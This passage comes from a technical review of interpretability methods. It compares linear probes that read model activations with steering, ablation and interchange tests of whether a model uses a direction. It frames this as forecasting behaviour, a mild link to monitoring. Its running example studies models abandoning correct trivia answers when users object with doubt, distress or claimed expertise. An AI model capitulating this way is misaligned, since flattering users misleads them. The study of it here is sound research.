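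Raising λ sometimes improves steering a lot with little loss in reading. For truthfulness in Llama, raising it to ten times the average variance lowered the AUROC by only 0.0065, from 0.960, and raised the steering effect from 21 to 74 percent of the mean difference's. An intermediate λ can therefore work much better than either end of the range when one direction has to serve both purposes. These results give no reason to choose the mean difference if the direction will only be used to read similar inputs.

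### Directions that hardly vary

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why a probe can decode well through directions that have almost no effect. They break the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose scores are uncorrelated across the data. In the notation used here, a ridge probe's weight on one of these directions is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ)

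Even a direction unrelated to the target will have some covariance with it in a finite sample. This covariance is typically about σ_v σ_y/√n, where n is the number of examples and σ_v and σ_y are the standard deviations of the direction's score and the target. An unregularized probe divides the covariance by the variance σ_v², so the typical weight is σ_y/(σ_v √n). With 8,000 examples and σ_y = 1, this is about 0.01 when σ_v is 1, but about 1.1 when σ_v is 0.01. A positive λ limits how large these accidental weights get for low-variance directions.

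They tested the argument on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about named people born between 1900 and 1999. The probes predicted a person's birth year from the activation at the end of the name. The intervention replaced one person's score along the direction with another's, and the model then completed "was born in 19". A perfect intervention would have changed the predicted decade to the second person's. They trained DAS to produce this outcome, fitted ridge probes with many values of λ, and kept the ridge probe whose interventions worked best.

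| Direction | Squared error in reading birth year | Squared error in decades after the swap | Angle to DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularized probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The reading error is scaled so that birth years have a variance of 1, so the unregularized probe explained about 93 percent of the variance and the DAS direction about 31 percent. But swapping along the unregularized probe did no better than leaving the activation unchanged. Swapping along the ridge probe or the DAS direction roughly halved the error, though the typical miss was still 25 years.

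The unregularized probe's lead in reading the behavior came partly from overfitting. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on 80 percent of the prompts, the unregularized probe had an error of 0.38 on the rest, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe. Researchers could therefore have rejected it with an ordinary check on held-out data, without any intervention.

The other experiment, which is harder to explain away, used a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The researchers could calculate exactly what probability the network should assign to each state, and what it should predict after any change to those probabilities. The unregularized probe was more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, with an error of 0.0004 compared with 0.005, but steering with the unregularized probe had almost no effect. When they fitted it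 on the complete set of short sequences, over 90 percent of its squared weight lay along a single direction in which the network's activations had a variance of only about 10⁻¹⁸.

Such a probe looks fragile under distribution shift, because its large weight would also magnify any small change along a direction in which activations normally hardly vary. Emneby and colleagues did not test this. They fitted their ridge probe to labels but used interventions to choose λ, so it is not purely correlational either. The result supports using a modest number of interventions to select among probes, which takes much less compute than training a direction on them.

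Tiwari and colleagues found a related problem when they tried to use the weights of their truth probe to identify the features Gemma-2-9B uses to choose between True and False. They ranked 16,384 learned features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how much a small change in the feature affected the model's choice. The top 100 features on the two lists had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the probe's weights still missed most of the 100 features with the largest effects.

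Removing the probe direction itself did affect behavior, reversing the answer on 18.1 percent of statements. Removing the 16 features most aligned with it reversed only 6.1 percent, but removing 16 chosen for both alignment and strength of activation reversed 17.6 percent. As with brain recordings, weights are informative only when considered together with the activity they multiply.

They also had to set aside a logistic probe because its weights depended so much on the penalty. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent whatever the penalty, but the most heavily weighted features changed. Of all the features in the top 30 with either no penalty or the strongest penalty, only about 7 percent were in both lists. Training accuracy therefore can't identify one of these probes as the direction the model uses.

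### Restricting a probe to directions that affect the output

If probes lose steering power to directions with little effect, one remedy is to exclude those directions before training. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, do this with what they call causal probes. They first calculate how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to each direction v, a quantity they call capacity:

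capacity(v) = √(vᵀGv), with G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here p is the vector of next-token probabilities. Each entry of the matrix J is the rate at which one token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) changes with one entry of the activation. For each concept, they average G over example texts and several upcoming tokens, and keep the 128 perpendicular directions with the highest capacity. They then train an ordinary linear probe, moving it back into the space these directions span after every training step.

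They tried this on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The examples were short texts that GPT-4.1-mini wrote with or without the concept. Median detection accuracy was 90.4 percent for causal probes and 93.8 percent for unrestricted ones. The steering score, which combined how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, improved by a median of 118 percent in Gemma, 57 percent in Qwen, 23 percent in Mistral and 17 percent in Llama. Causal probes often did about as well as the mean difference, which already had 26 percent more capacity than ordinary probes.

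So most of the readable information was also available in directions that can affect the output. But capacity includes any effect on the next-token probabilities, even one unrelated to the concept. A causal probe, which is a classifier restricted to influential directions, therefore still needs an intervention test to show that its direction influences the behavior in question.

The effect of a direction also depended on the text. Shafran and Geva calculated which direction would most promote a concept at a given point in one text and applied it in another. There, it aligned with the desired change at most 40 percent as well as the second text's own best direction did, and less than 10 percent as well in early layers. A steering test on one set of prompts may therefore be weak evidence of how strongly the same direction affects the model on others.

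### Choosing a layer

A researcher must choose a layer as well as a direction, and the best layer for reading may not be the best for steering. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied five emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained a probe at every layer, then added emotion directions at one layer at a time and had another model rate the emotion in the generated text.

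| Model | Layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Steering Qwen toward joy at layer 27, its last layer, raised joy's rated probability by 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much, with a confidence interval that just included zero. The gap of about 26-fold that Wang and colleagues emphasize compares steering at layer 27 alone with steering at four layers in the middle of the network at once.

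They conclude that in every model the effective layers lie in a narrow band, from about half to three quarters of the way through the network. Sadeghi and Becker's layer sweep gives reason to doubt that this holds for other concepts. In Llama, the mean difference for truthfulness steered best at layer 10 of 32, and its effect fell from 0.46 there to 0.01 at layer 28. For sentiment, the effect rose from 0.30 to 1.14 between the same layers. The best AUROC for reading truthfulness hardly changed, from 0.95 at layer 10 to 0.94 at layer 28.

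Steering late in the network has few layers left to act through, but this doesn't matter for forecasting. In Qwen, the name of the target emotion typically entered the model's 50 most likely next tokens at layer 23. A probe after that layer may read an output that is nearly determined, which could help predict the next word even where steering fails. Choosing a layer by its steering effect could therefore exclude one that is useful for forecasting.

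### What the probes predicted

All five experiments compare reading with steering, but someone choosing a forecaster needs to know how well a direction predicts what the model will do next. Most of the labels instead describe a text or a fact in the world, such as whether a review is positive. Emneby and colleagues, for instance, fitted their probes to people's true birth years rather than the years Llama would give. The DAS direction was the worst at reading the true years, but it could still be good at predicting the model's answers, including its mistakes.

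Labels based on whether statements are true can differ greatly from labels based on what the model says about them, so knowing whether a statement is true may not be enough to predict the model's answer. When Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma to answer incorrectly, their direction still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model labeled only 40 percent of the statements correctly.

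Sadeghi and Becker made one real forecast. They asked the models 4,000 factual questions from PopQA, allowed them to reply "I don't know", and collected six answers to each question. A probe used the activation at the end of the question to predict whether none of the six would be correct. Its AUROC on questions not used to fit it was 0.92 in Llama, 0.95 in Qwen and 0.93 in Gemma. The model declined to answer most of the questions it never answered correctly, so the probe was largely predicting abstention.

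The gap between the reading and steering directions was also smaller for this behavior. When both directions disturbed neutral text equally, the mean difference raised abstention on questions with uncertain wrong answers by 44 percentage points in Llama, and the probe raised it by 32. The increases were 30 and 28 points in Qwen, and both were 18 in Gemma. However, Sadeghi and Becker did not report how well the mean difference would have forecast abstention, and all the questions came from the same collection.

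Wang and colleagues tested how well probes recognize the emotion in an input under a distribution shift. Emotion probes fitted on audio were right on 56 percent of texts, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Moving a probe between two text collections lowered its accuracy by 16 points. They did not compare the probes with a direction chosen for its causal effect. None of the five experiments measured forecasts of a model's behavior under distribution shift, so their steering results do not show which direction would forecast better under those conditions.

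## Testing whether the model uses a direction

Intervening on a direction is easy, but the result can miss a direction the model uses, or suggest that it uses one it doesn't normally use. Most of the work is therefore in checking for these errors.

### A procedure

To test a candidate flip direction for the Canberra case, a researcher should run each conversation twice, with and without the intervention, using questions set aside before fitting the direction. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran such a test, they ablated the direction at every layer, which can alter the model's first answer as well as its response to the objection. They therefore compared only questions that the model first answered correctly in both runs. They also computed confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because conversations about the same question tend to turn out alike.

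The probe and the intervention must act on the same vector, which is easy to get wrong. Jiang notes that the usual code for Pythia, a family of small open transformers, returns the last layer's vector after a final rescaling. A researcher who fits a probe to that vector and then ablates the layer's own output, before the rescaling, is using two different vectors.

Removing any direction disturbs the model a little, so the ablation needs a comparison with random directions. Random directions of the same length are not always enough, because a probe's direction often carries tens of times more variance, and removing that much variance might do damage whatever the direction encodes. Jiang therefore drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to the probe's, usually within 20 percent. Ablating these did almost no damage in any of 32 comparisons, so the damage from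 ablating the probe's direction was specific to that direction.

Comparing variances can also reveal the opposite problem, an ablation that removes too little to be a useful test. In one model, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, so ablating it removed almost nothing, and the 0.02 percent drop in accuracy didn't show whether the model used the direction. Jiang disregards single-direction ablations when the probe's direction has less than three times the variance of a random one.

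The researcher must also read the output, because a model that starts repeating itself will flip less often without defending its answer. In Aamir and Bin Adil's study, the software needed for ablation made Llama-3.1-8B fall into repetition in 13 percent of conversations, compared with under 1 percent for faster software running the same weights. This happened equally often with and without the ablation, so it didn't bias the comparison, but the model behaved differently than it did in their other experiments. Lower numerical precision also changed about one outcome label in ten, which could easily hide an effect of a few percentage points.

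The last step is to fit a new probe to the ablated activations, to see whether the information is still there.

### What each intervention can establish

If ablation lowers the flip rate, the model's flips on those prompts depend partly on the direction. However, ablation sets the score to 0, which is not always neutral. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe this problem for single neurons, and the same arithmetic applies to a direction. They place every intervention on a scale

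λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where v is the value the researcher sets, m is the midpoint between the scores of two matched inputs, and Δ is the other input's score minus this one's. The untouched input is at λ = 1, its partner's value is at −1, and the neutral midpoint is at 0.

Suppose a conversation that ends in a flip has a score of 5 and a matched one that ends in a hold has a score of 3. Then m is 4 and Δ is −2. Setting the flip's score to 0 gives λ = −4, which is four times as far from the midpoint as a real hold. A researcher who does this to remove a signal has instead steered the model strongly toward a hold. Setting the score to 4 would remove the difference between the two conversations without adding anything.

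Steering shows that adding the direction is enough to change behavior, but not that the model normally uses the direction, because the added amount may push the activations to values that no real input produces. A useful check is to steer both ways, since a direction that controls flipping should raise the flip rate when added and lower it when subtracted.

An interchange intervention uses only scores that real inputs produce, so it is the closest of the three to forecasting, which also relies on natural differences in the score. But it combines one input's score with the rest of another input's activation, and that combination may never occur without the intervention.

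These tests can give different results at the same place in a network. In a model fine-tuned to track whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, Jiang replaced the whole activation at one position, one layer before the end. This restored 97.5 percent of the gap in logits between the right and wrong inputs. But ablating any single direction Jiang tried there had almost no effect.

### When ablation misses a direction that matters

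The two-number example h = (y, y) shows how this can happen. Let y be 1 before a flip and −1 before a hold, and suppose the model flips whenever the sum of the two entries is positive. Ablating one entry doesn't change the sign of the sum, so every reply stays the same. Neither entry passes the ablation test, even though each predicts flips perfectly and the model uses both. The reply stops depending on y only when both entries are ablated.

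If the later layers read only the second entry, ablating the first still changes nothing, but this time the model doesn't use the first entry. A single ablation can't distinguish the two cases. Both copies also forecast equally well until they differ on new inputs.

Jiang looked for this kind of redundancy in small four-layer networks trained on three tasks: tracking whether a count is odd or even, combining reorderings of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed one probe direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the first two tasks, removing that direction lowered the networks' accuracy by between 0 and 4.9 percent, which many researchers would take as evidence that the networks didn't use the information.

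Jiang then tried erasure, with a preset limit on how many directions to remove. The cost to the network was measured as

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A loss of 1 means the network is guessing. On the same two tasks, erasure caused a loss of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 0.04.

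The result was similar in two larger pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on the odd-or-even task, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M (Mamba is an architecture that carries a running state forward instead of using attention). Erasure caused losses of 0.71 and 0.89, respectively, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random removal. A loss of 0.71 would lower a model's accuracy on a yes-or-no task from 98 percent to about 64 percent.

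These averages come from four training runs per model, and the runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. Erasure brought the probe down to chance within the limit of 256 out of 768 directions in only 4 of the 16 runs across the two models and two tasks. On the bracket task, Pythia lost 0.42 when 256 random directions were removed, so its loss of 0.92 under erasure is harder to interpret. In one run of the small Mamba network, a new linear probe was at chance after 23 directions were removed, but the network still solved the task. The information may have remained in a nonlinear form, which this kind of erasure doesn't remove.

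Jiang correctly concludes that single-direction ablation can't show whether a model needs the information a probe reads. But someone choosing a direction to forecast with is asking a narrower question, whether the model uses that particular direction. On the bracket task, ablating one direction reduced a network's accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe recovered fully. The network was using that direction, although the same information was available elsewhere. A clear drop in accuracy is therefore evidence that the model uses a direction, but the lack of a drop is a poor reason to reject one. Erasure yields a set of up to 256 directions and doesn't identify which of them to monitor.

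The choice of layer can also produce a false negative. In the small Mamba network, probes for bracket depth were perfect at two layers. Ablation reduced performance by 12 to 14 percent at one layer and had no effect at the other, so the result depended on which of the two the researcher chose to test.

### When later layers compensate

Even if an ablation removes something the model uses, later layers can partly compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the logit of the model's original top answer.

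After a layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70 percent of the drop in the logit, so a removal that would otherwise have lowered it by 10 lowered it by only about 3. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant.

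Some of this recovery comes from rescaling. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a component can shrink the stream, so the division leaves the remaining components with more influence on the logits. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this rescaling contributes, on average, about 30 percent of an attention head's direct effect, but describes the recovery as noisy and hard to summarize in one number.

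Ahmad and colleagues offer a different account, in which most of the apparent repair comes from components that were already opposing the ablated one. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons step by step from their normal values toward their values on the opposite statement, and measured how much a later component r supported the right verdict. Over that range the contribution was close to a straight line:

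E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the component's contribution when the core neurons are at the midpoint, and γ_r is its response to them. When γ_r is negative, the component always counteracts the core neurons. Weakening the core neurons reduces this effect, which looks like a repair. For example, one late neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from lowering support for the right verdict by 2.1 logits to raising it by 3.9 as the researchers pushed the core neurons further.

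Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the core neurons. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the settings in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the change here. The earlier 30 percent is a share of a different quantity in different models, so the two figures don't conflict. The study covers one task with a one-word answer, so it is unclear how much of the compensation in longer replies works this way.

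The change in behavior after an ablation is a net effect, so it can be much smaller than the direction's own contribution. Testing several intermediate values, as Ahmad and colleagues did, is more informative than deleting the direction once, because a steady change in behavior is visible even when the total change is modest.

### When an intervention opens an unused route

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that takes a number x, computes the hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which is always x. The output doesn't depend on the first hidden value. The second would affect the output but is 0 for every input, so only the third carries x to the output.

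A base input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base's score along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the source's adds (2, 2, 0) to the base's hidden values, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. But the swap left the third value unchanged. It used a difference in the first value, which has no effect on the output, to change the second, which is normally zero. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

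They found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search on the hidden units of a feed-forward block to find a direction for the order of the names. Earlier work had found that this block contributed little to the task, but swapping values along the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent.

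At least three quarters of the dimensions in that space have no effect on the block's output. When the researchers removed the direction's component in those dimensions, the swap reduced the preference by only 13.5 percent. Swapping all the block's hidden units at once made the preference slightly stronger. When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers, the search found a direction with a larger effect.

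A direction in the residual stream, taken after the same layer, passed these checks. Swapping along it reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, so the model favored the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5 percent without the component that the main name-copying attention heads can't read. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer for such tests because every earlier update at that position must pass through it.

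Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that information in a network need not align exactly with the dimensions that the next step uses, so even a correct direction will usually have a component with no effect. They apply the check to the third hidden value in the small network, which is the correct direction. Removing its ineffective component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

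The result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues first rescale it to length 1 and then swap along it, which makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one line in the space affects the output. So neither version of the check can distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one in this small network. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where many dimensions affect the output and removing the ineffective component had very different consequences for the two directions.

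Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the experiments. The swap in the feed-forward block changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this job, so shifting the preference halfway is a substantial effect for one of them. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, because it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and did not test it on others. The name experiment did use new names and sentences for testing. Both groups agree about the residual stream, where swapping along one direction changed the answer in 70 to 75 percent of cases.

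The dispute matters for forecasting because the misleading direction passes a causal test but predicts the output as a correlational probe does. In the small network, its score is x/√2, so it predicts the output perfectly. But that score comes entirely from the first hidden value, which the network does not use to compute the output.

### How much freedom the search may have

A more flexible search is more likely to produce false positives. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the researcher may transform the activations with any reversible function, instead of only rotating them, before swapping part of them. The main assumptions are that different inputs leave different activations and that the activations can produce every possible output. Roughly,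 a flexible enough function can recognize the input from its activation and then supply an activation that gives the desired answer, so the function itself carries out the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed that swaps can produce the predicted answer even when a model can't do the task. With nonlinear maps, swaps did so 100 percent of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the name task. Restricting the search to straight directions avoids this problem but assumes that the model stores the information linearly. They see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

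A single direction has far less freedom than these maps, so the proof does not undermine ordinary ablation or steering results. It does suggest a control for any method that trains a direction on the results of interventions, running the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the real model is little evidence that the model uses the direction.

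### The capitulation study

Aamir and Bin Adil applied many of these precautions to the behavior in the Canberra example. They asked eight models up to 568 trivia questions and objected to the answers in four ways, each with five wordings: plain doubt, an appeal to an expert, an expression of distress, and a claim that other people disagreed.

They computed the mean difference between flips and holds within each question that produced both, then averaged over questions, so that the direction wouldn't simply separate hard questions from easy ones. To calculate the AUROC, they left out one question at a time, refitted the direction on the rest and scored the conversations about the omitted question. The scores came from the last token before the model's second reply, so they are forecasts, though only for new questions of the same kind.

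To pass their "validation gate", a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70. It also had to exceed the average result with shuffled flip and hold labels by two standard deviations. To check the method, they fitted a direction to distinguish conversations with an objection from those without one, and it separated them perfectly in every model. They then ablated the flip direction in three models.

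| Model | AUROC | Passed | Change in flip rate, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.678 | no | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | no | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | no | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | yes | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | yes | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.569 | no | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.655 | no | not tested |
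| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | yes | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the flip rate fell by about a quarter, from 17.8 to 13.0 percent, so either most of the behavior does not depend on this direction or the model compensates for its loss. The share of replies with no clear answer hardly changed, which suggests that the model kept its answer more often rather than replying unclearly. Llama-3.1-8B showed no detectable effect, and its interval excludes a fall as large as Qwen's.

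Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance, because only the direction that passed the gate comfortably had an effect. Three models are too few to support this, because even if AUROC and causal effect were unrelated, the model with the highest AUROC would show the largest fall one time in three. The estimates also don't rise steadily with AUROC, since the direction that failed the gate had a larger estimated effect than the one that barely passed. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a fall of 4.8 points, and the difference between the two Qwen results is about the size of its standard error.

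The contrast between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B is clearer, but those models differ in much more than AUROC. Qwen2.5-14B would have been a useful fourth case. Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that ablation would have no effect in that model, but they postponed the run because of its cost.

Other evidence counts against a general rule that the model uses whatever a probe can read accurately. Jiang's probes were nearly perfect on tasks where ablating their directions did almost nothing, and amnesic probing experiments on BERT found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much the model used it. A better test would compare many directions within one model.

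The Qwen result also calls for caution because the negative control was the failed direction in a smaller model, rather than a set of random directions in Qwen2.5-7B itself. In addition, each model saw each kind of objection only once per question, so every matched flip and hold involved different kinds of objection, and the direction may partly encode which kind the user chose. When Aamir and Bin Adil fitted a separate direction for each kind, the four directions in Qwen2.5-7B all pointed somewhat the same way, with cosine similarities from 0.10 to 0.50. The original direction therefore probably does not detect only the type of objection.

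### A readable direction that did not steer

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction that was easy to read but had little effect on behavior. They started from the finding that people tend to take more risk after a loss on paper than after a settled one. They gave Gemma 3 4B short scenarios with settled or unsettled outcomes and asked it to choose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5.

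The direction was the mean difference between settled and unsettled scenarios at layer 18, computed from 756 matched pairs. On 756 new pairs, the settled scenario had the higher score 91 percent of the time. This was 93 percent for 28 pairs that another language model wrote, and 81 percent for the 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment choice.

Steering toward "settled" at four strengths raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs. Steering the other way also raised it by 12 francs, when it should have lowered it. The median change was zero every time. Walsh and Barkett tested one layer and added the direction only at the last token, and they give no confidence intervals for these changes. Only about three quarters of the 648 prompts produced usable answers both with and without steering. The direction may still matter at another layer or for another decision.

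The direction failed to steer the model's choices, and it was also of little use for predicting them, because it mainly tracked what the scenario said. Across all prompts, a score one standard deviation higher went with a wager 84 francs higher, but that difference fell to 5 francs after Walsh and Barkett accounted for the topic, the amount and other features of the prompt. Within matched pairs, the difference in score had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference in wager and 0.001 with the difference in risk level.

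## Why a direction the model uses can still forecast badly

Even if tests correctly show that the model uses a direction and that changing its score changes the behavior, the score may still forecast the behavior poorly. The tests measure what happens when a researcher changes the score, but a forecast relies on how the score varies between inputs without intervention.

To see how the two can come apart, let m be the score, and let a conversation's tendency to end in a flip be

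tendency = βm + r

where β is a constant and r stands for everything else that matters. Adding an amount a to the score raises the tendency by βa, whatever m and r are. But if m and r vary independently, m accounts for only this share of the variation in the tendency:

β²σ_m² / (β²σ_m² + σ_r²)

Here σ_m and σ_r are the standard deviations of m and r across the inputs. The steering effect depends only on β, but the forecast also depends on how much m and r vary, which can change from one set of inputs to the next. β may also differ between inputs, or between small natural differences and the large ones a researcher imposes.

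### When the cause hardly varies

Suppose β and σ_r are both 1. If the scores in the fitting conversations have a standard deviation of 2, m accounts for 80 percent of the variation in the tendency to flip. If the standard deviation in the new conversations is 0.2, m accounts for 4 percent. Adding 2 to the score raises the tendency by 2 in both sets, so a steering experiment would not reveal the drop. The spread could shrink this way if the direction tracks how forcefully the user objects, and the fitting data mix mild and angry objections while almost all the new users are polite.

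If a direction's score never varies, it can't help predict anything, however large the direction's causal effect. The dormant hidden value in Makelov and colleagues' small network is an example. Low variation might also help explain why some sites with strong causal effects only weakly predict correct answers.

A researcher can check for this problem without labels, interventions or replies by comparing the spread of scores on a sample of new inputs with the spread in the fitting data. A much smaller spread suggests the problem but doesn't confirm it, because r may vary less too.

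A probe that relies on the same direction will forecast just as badly. A probe that reads the full activation may also pick up parts of r that still vary, but only if those parts improved its predictions on the fitting data enough to receive some weight.

### When another route produces the behavior

Suppose the model changes its answer when it is unsure (A) or when the user sounds upset (B), and otherwise keeps it. No user is upset in the conversations used for fitting. In those conversations, A therefore predicts every outcome, with an AUROC of 1, and ablating the direction that represents A stops the model from changing its answer.

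In the new conversations, A and B are each present half the time, independently of each other. Three quarters of them end in a flip, split equally among conversations with A alone, B alone and both. A is present in two thirds of the flips and in none of the holds. A random flip therefore scores above a random hold two thirds of the time and ties with it the remaining third, so the AUROC is 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.83. If A were present in only 10 percent of conversations, and B still in half, the AUROC would be 0.59. The model would still use A in the same way, since A would still decide the outcome whenever B is absent.

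In real models, removing a direction that clearly contributes to a behavior often reduces the behavior without eliminating it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a direction for a type of response it calls a derail. Removing the direction at all 80 layers of a model cut derails from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 cases and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derails. The model may have produced the 14 remaining derails through another route, or later layers may have compensated for the ablation. The fitted direction may also have been slightly wrong, since directions fitted to the two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.82 rather than 1.

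If a behavior survives ablation at a single place, that is weaker evidence of another route, because the information may already have spread. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's answer to one question influences its next answer. Ablating one direction at every token, throughout the layers where the model reads it, left at most 15 percent of this influence in 19 instruction-tuned models. Ablating it only at the answer token, in one layer, left between 16 and 88 percent, because later tokens had already picked up part of the information. In that case, the score at the answer token could still forecast well, since the surviving influence came from the same source. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) ablated a language direction in a small Qwen model. Ablating it at single early or middle layers left the share of Chinese characters in the output near the usual 0.89,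 while ablating it at layer 24 cut the share to 0.18.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found early evidence that a model's answer can be changed at many places in the model. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the name of a fact's subject, restores the normal activations at a few neighboring layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then edited the weights of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, one layer at a time to make it give a false answer.

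Across 652 facts, the tracing results barely helped predict where an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent. Edits succeeded so often at every layer tested except the last (over 96 percent on average) that there was little variance left to explain. But tracing also added little for other editing methods and goals, explaining at most another 3.2 percent. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. An intervention can therefore work well in a place that isn't necessarily where the answer normally comes from, and activity there may not predict the answer well.

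To check for another route, a researcher can ablate the direction throughout the network on new inputs. In the example, this lowers the flip rate from 75 to 50 percent, whereas in the fitting data it lowered the rate to 0. The flips that remain should also have lower scores on average than the flips the ablation prevents. Anyone who can run this test could also let the model reply normally and measure the AUROC directly, so the ablation helps explain a bad forecast but doesn't save work in finding one.

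A probe fitted to the same conversations would fail in the same way, because none of them included an upset user and so nothing in the data would lead the fit to give B any weight. Both the probe and a causally validated direction could do better at a later layer, if the two routes lead to a common signal there that the model is about to give in. Adding upset users to the fitting data would favor the probe over a single direction for A, because the probe can combine A and B.

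### When the effect depends on the rest of the state

Many steps in a network work like thresholds, so the same change in a score can matter a lot for one input and not at all for another. Suppose the model flips its answer when m + s exceeds 1, where m is the pressure from the user and s is the model's doubt about its own answer. The questions used for fitting are all of medium difficulty (s = 0.5), and m is either 0 or 1. The new questions are either easy (s = −0.5) or hard (s = 1.5).

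| Conversations | s | Outcome if m = 0 | Outcome if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting, medium questions | 0.5 | hold | flip |
| New, easy questions | −0.5 | hold | hold |
| New, hard questions | 1.5 | flip | flip |

In the fitting data, m predicts every outcome, and setting it to 0 stops the model from flipping. In the new data, question difficulty determines the outcome. If pressure is equally common on easy and hard questions, m no longer predicts the outcome and has an AUROC of 0.5. But adding 2 to m still steers the model, making it flip on every easy question, because m + s becomes 1.5 or 2.5.

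Less extreme shifts give results in between. Let k be the share of new cases with s between 0 and 1, where m decides the outcome, and let the rest be half easy and half hard. The AUROC of m is then 0.5 + k/2. An interchange intervention that switches m from 0 to 1, or the reverse, changes the outcome in exactly a share k of the new cases. So in this example, we can tell how well m will forecast from the effect of a swap on the new inputs, but not from the effect of a large steering step.

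In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B with mean-difference vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes. The effect varied widely within each set, and in several sets steering moved almost half of the inputs away from the intended answer. Part of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was option A or B, or Yes or No, even though the training data had balanced these. If natural differences in a score behave like this, a high score will mean more of the behavior on some inputs and less on others, so it will forecast poorly even if its average effect is positive.

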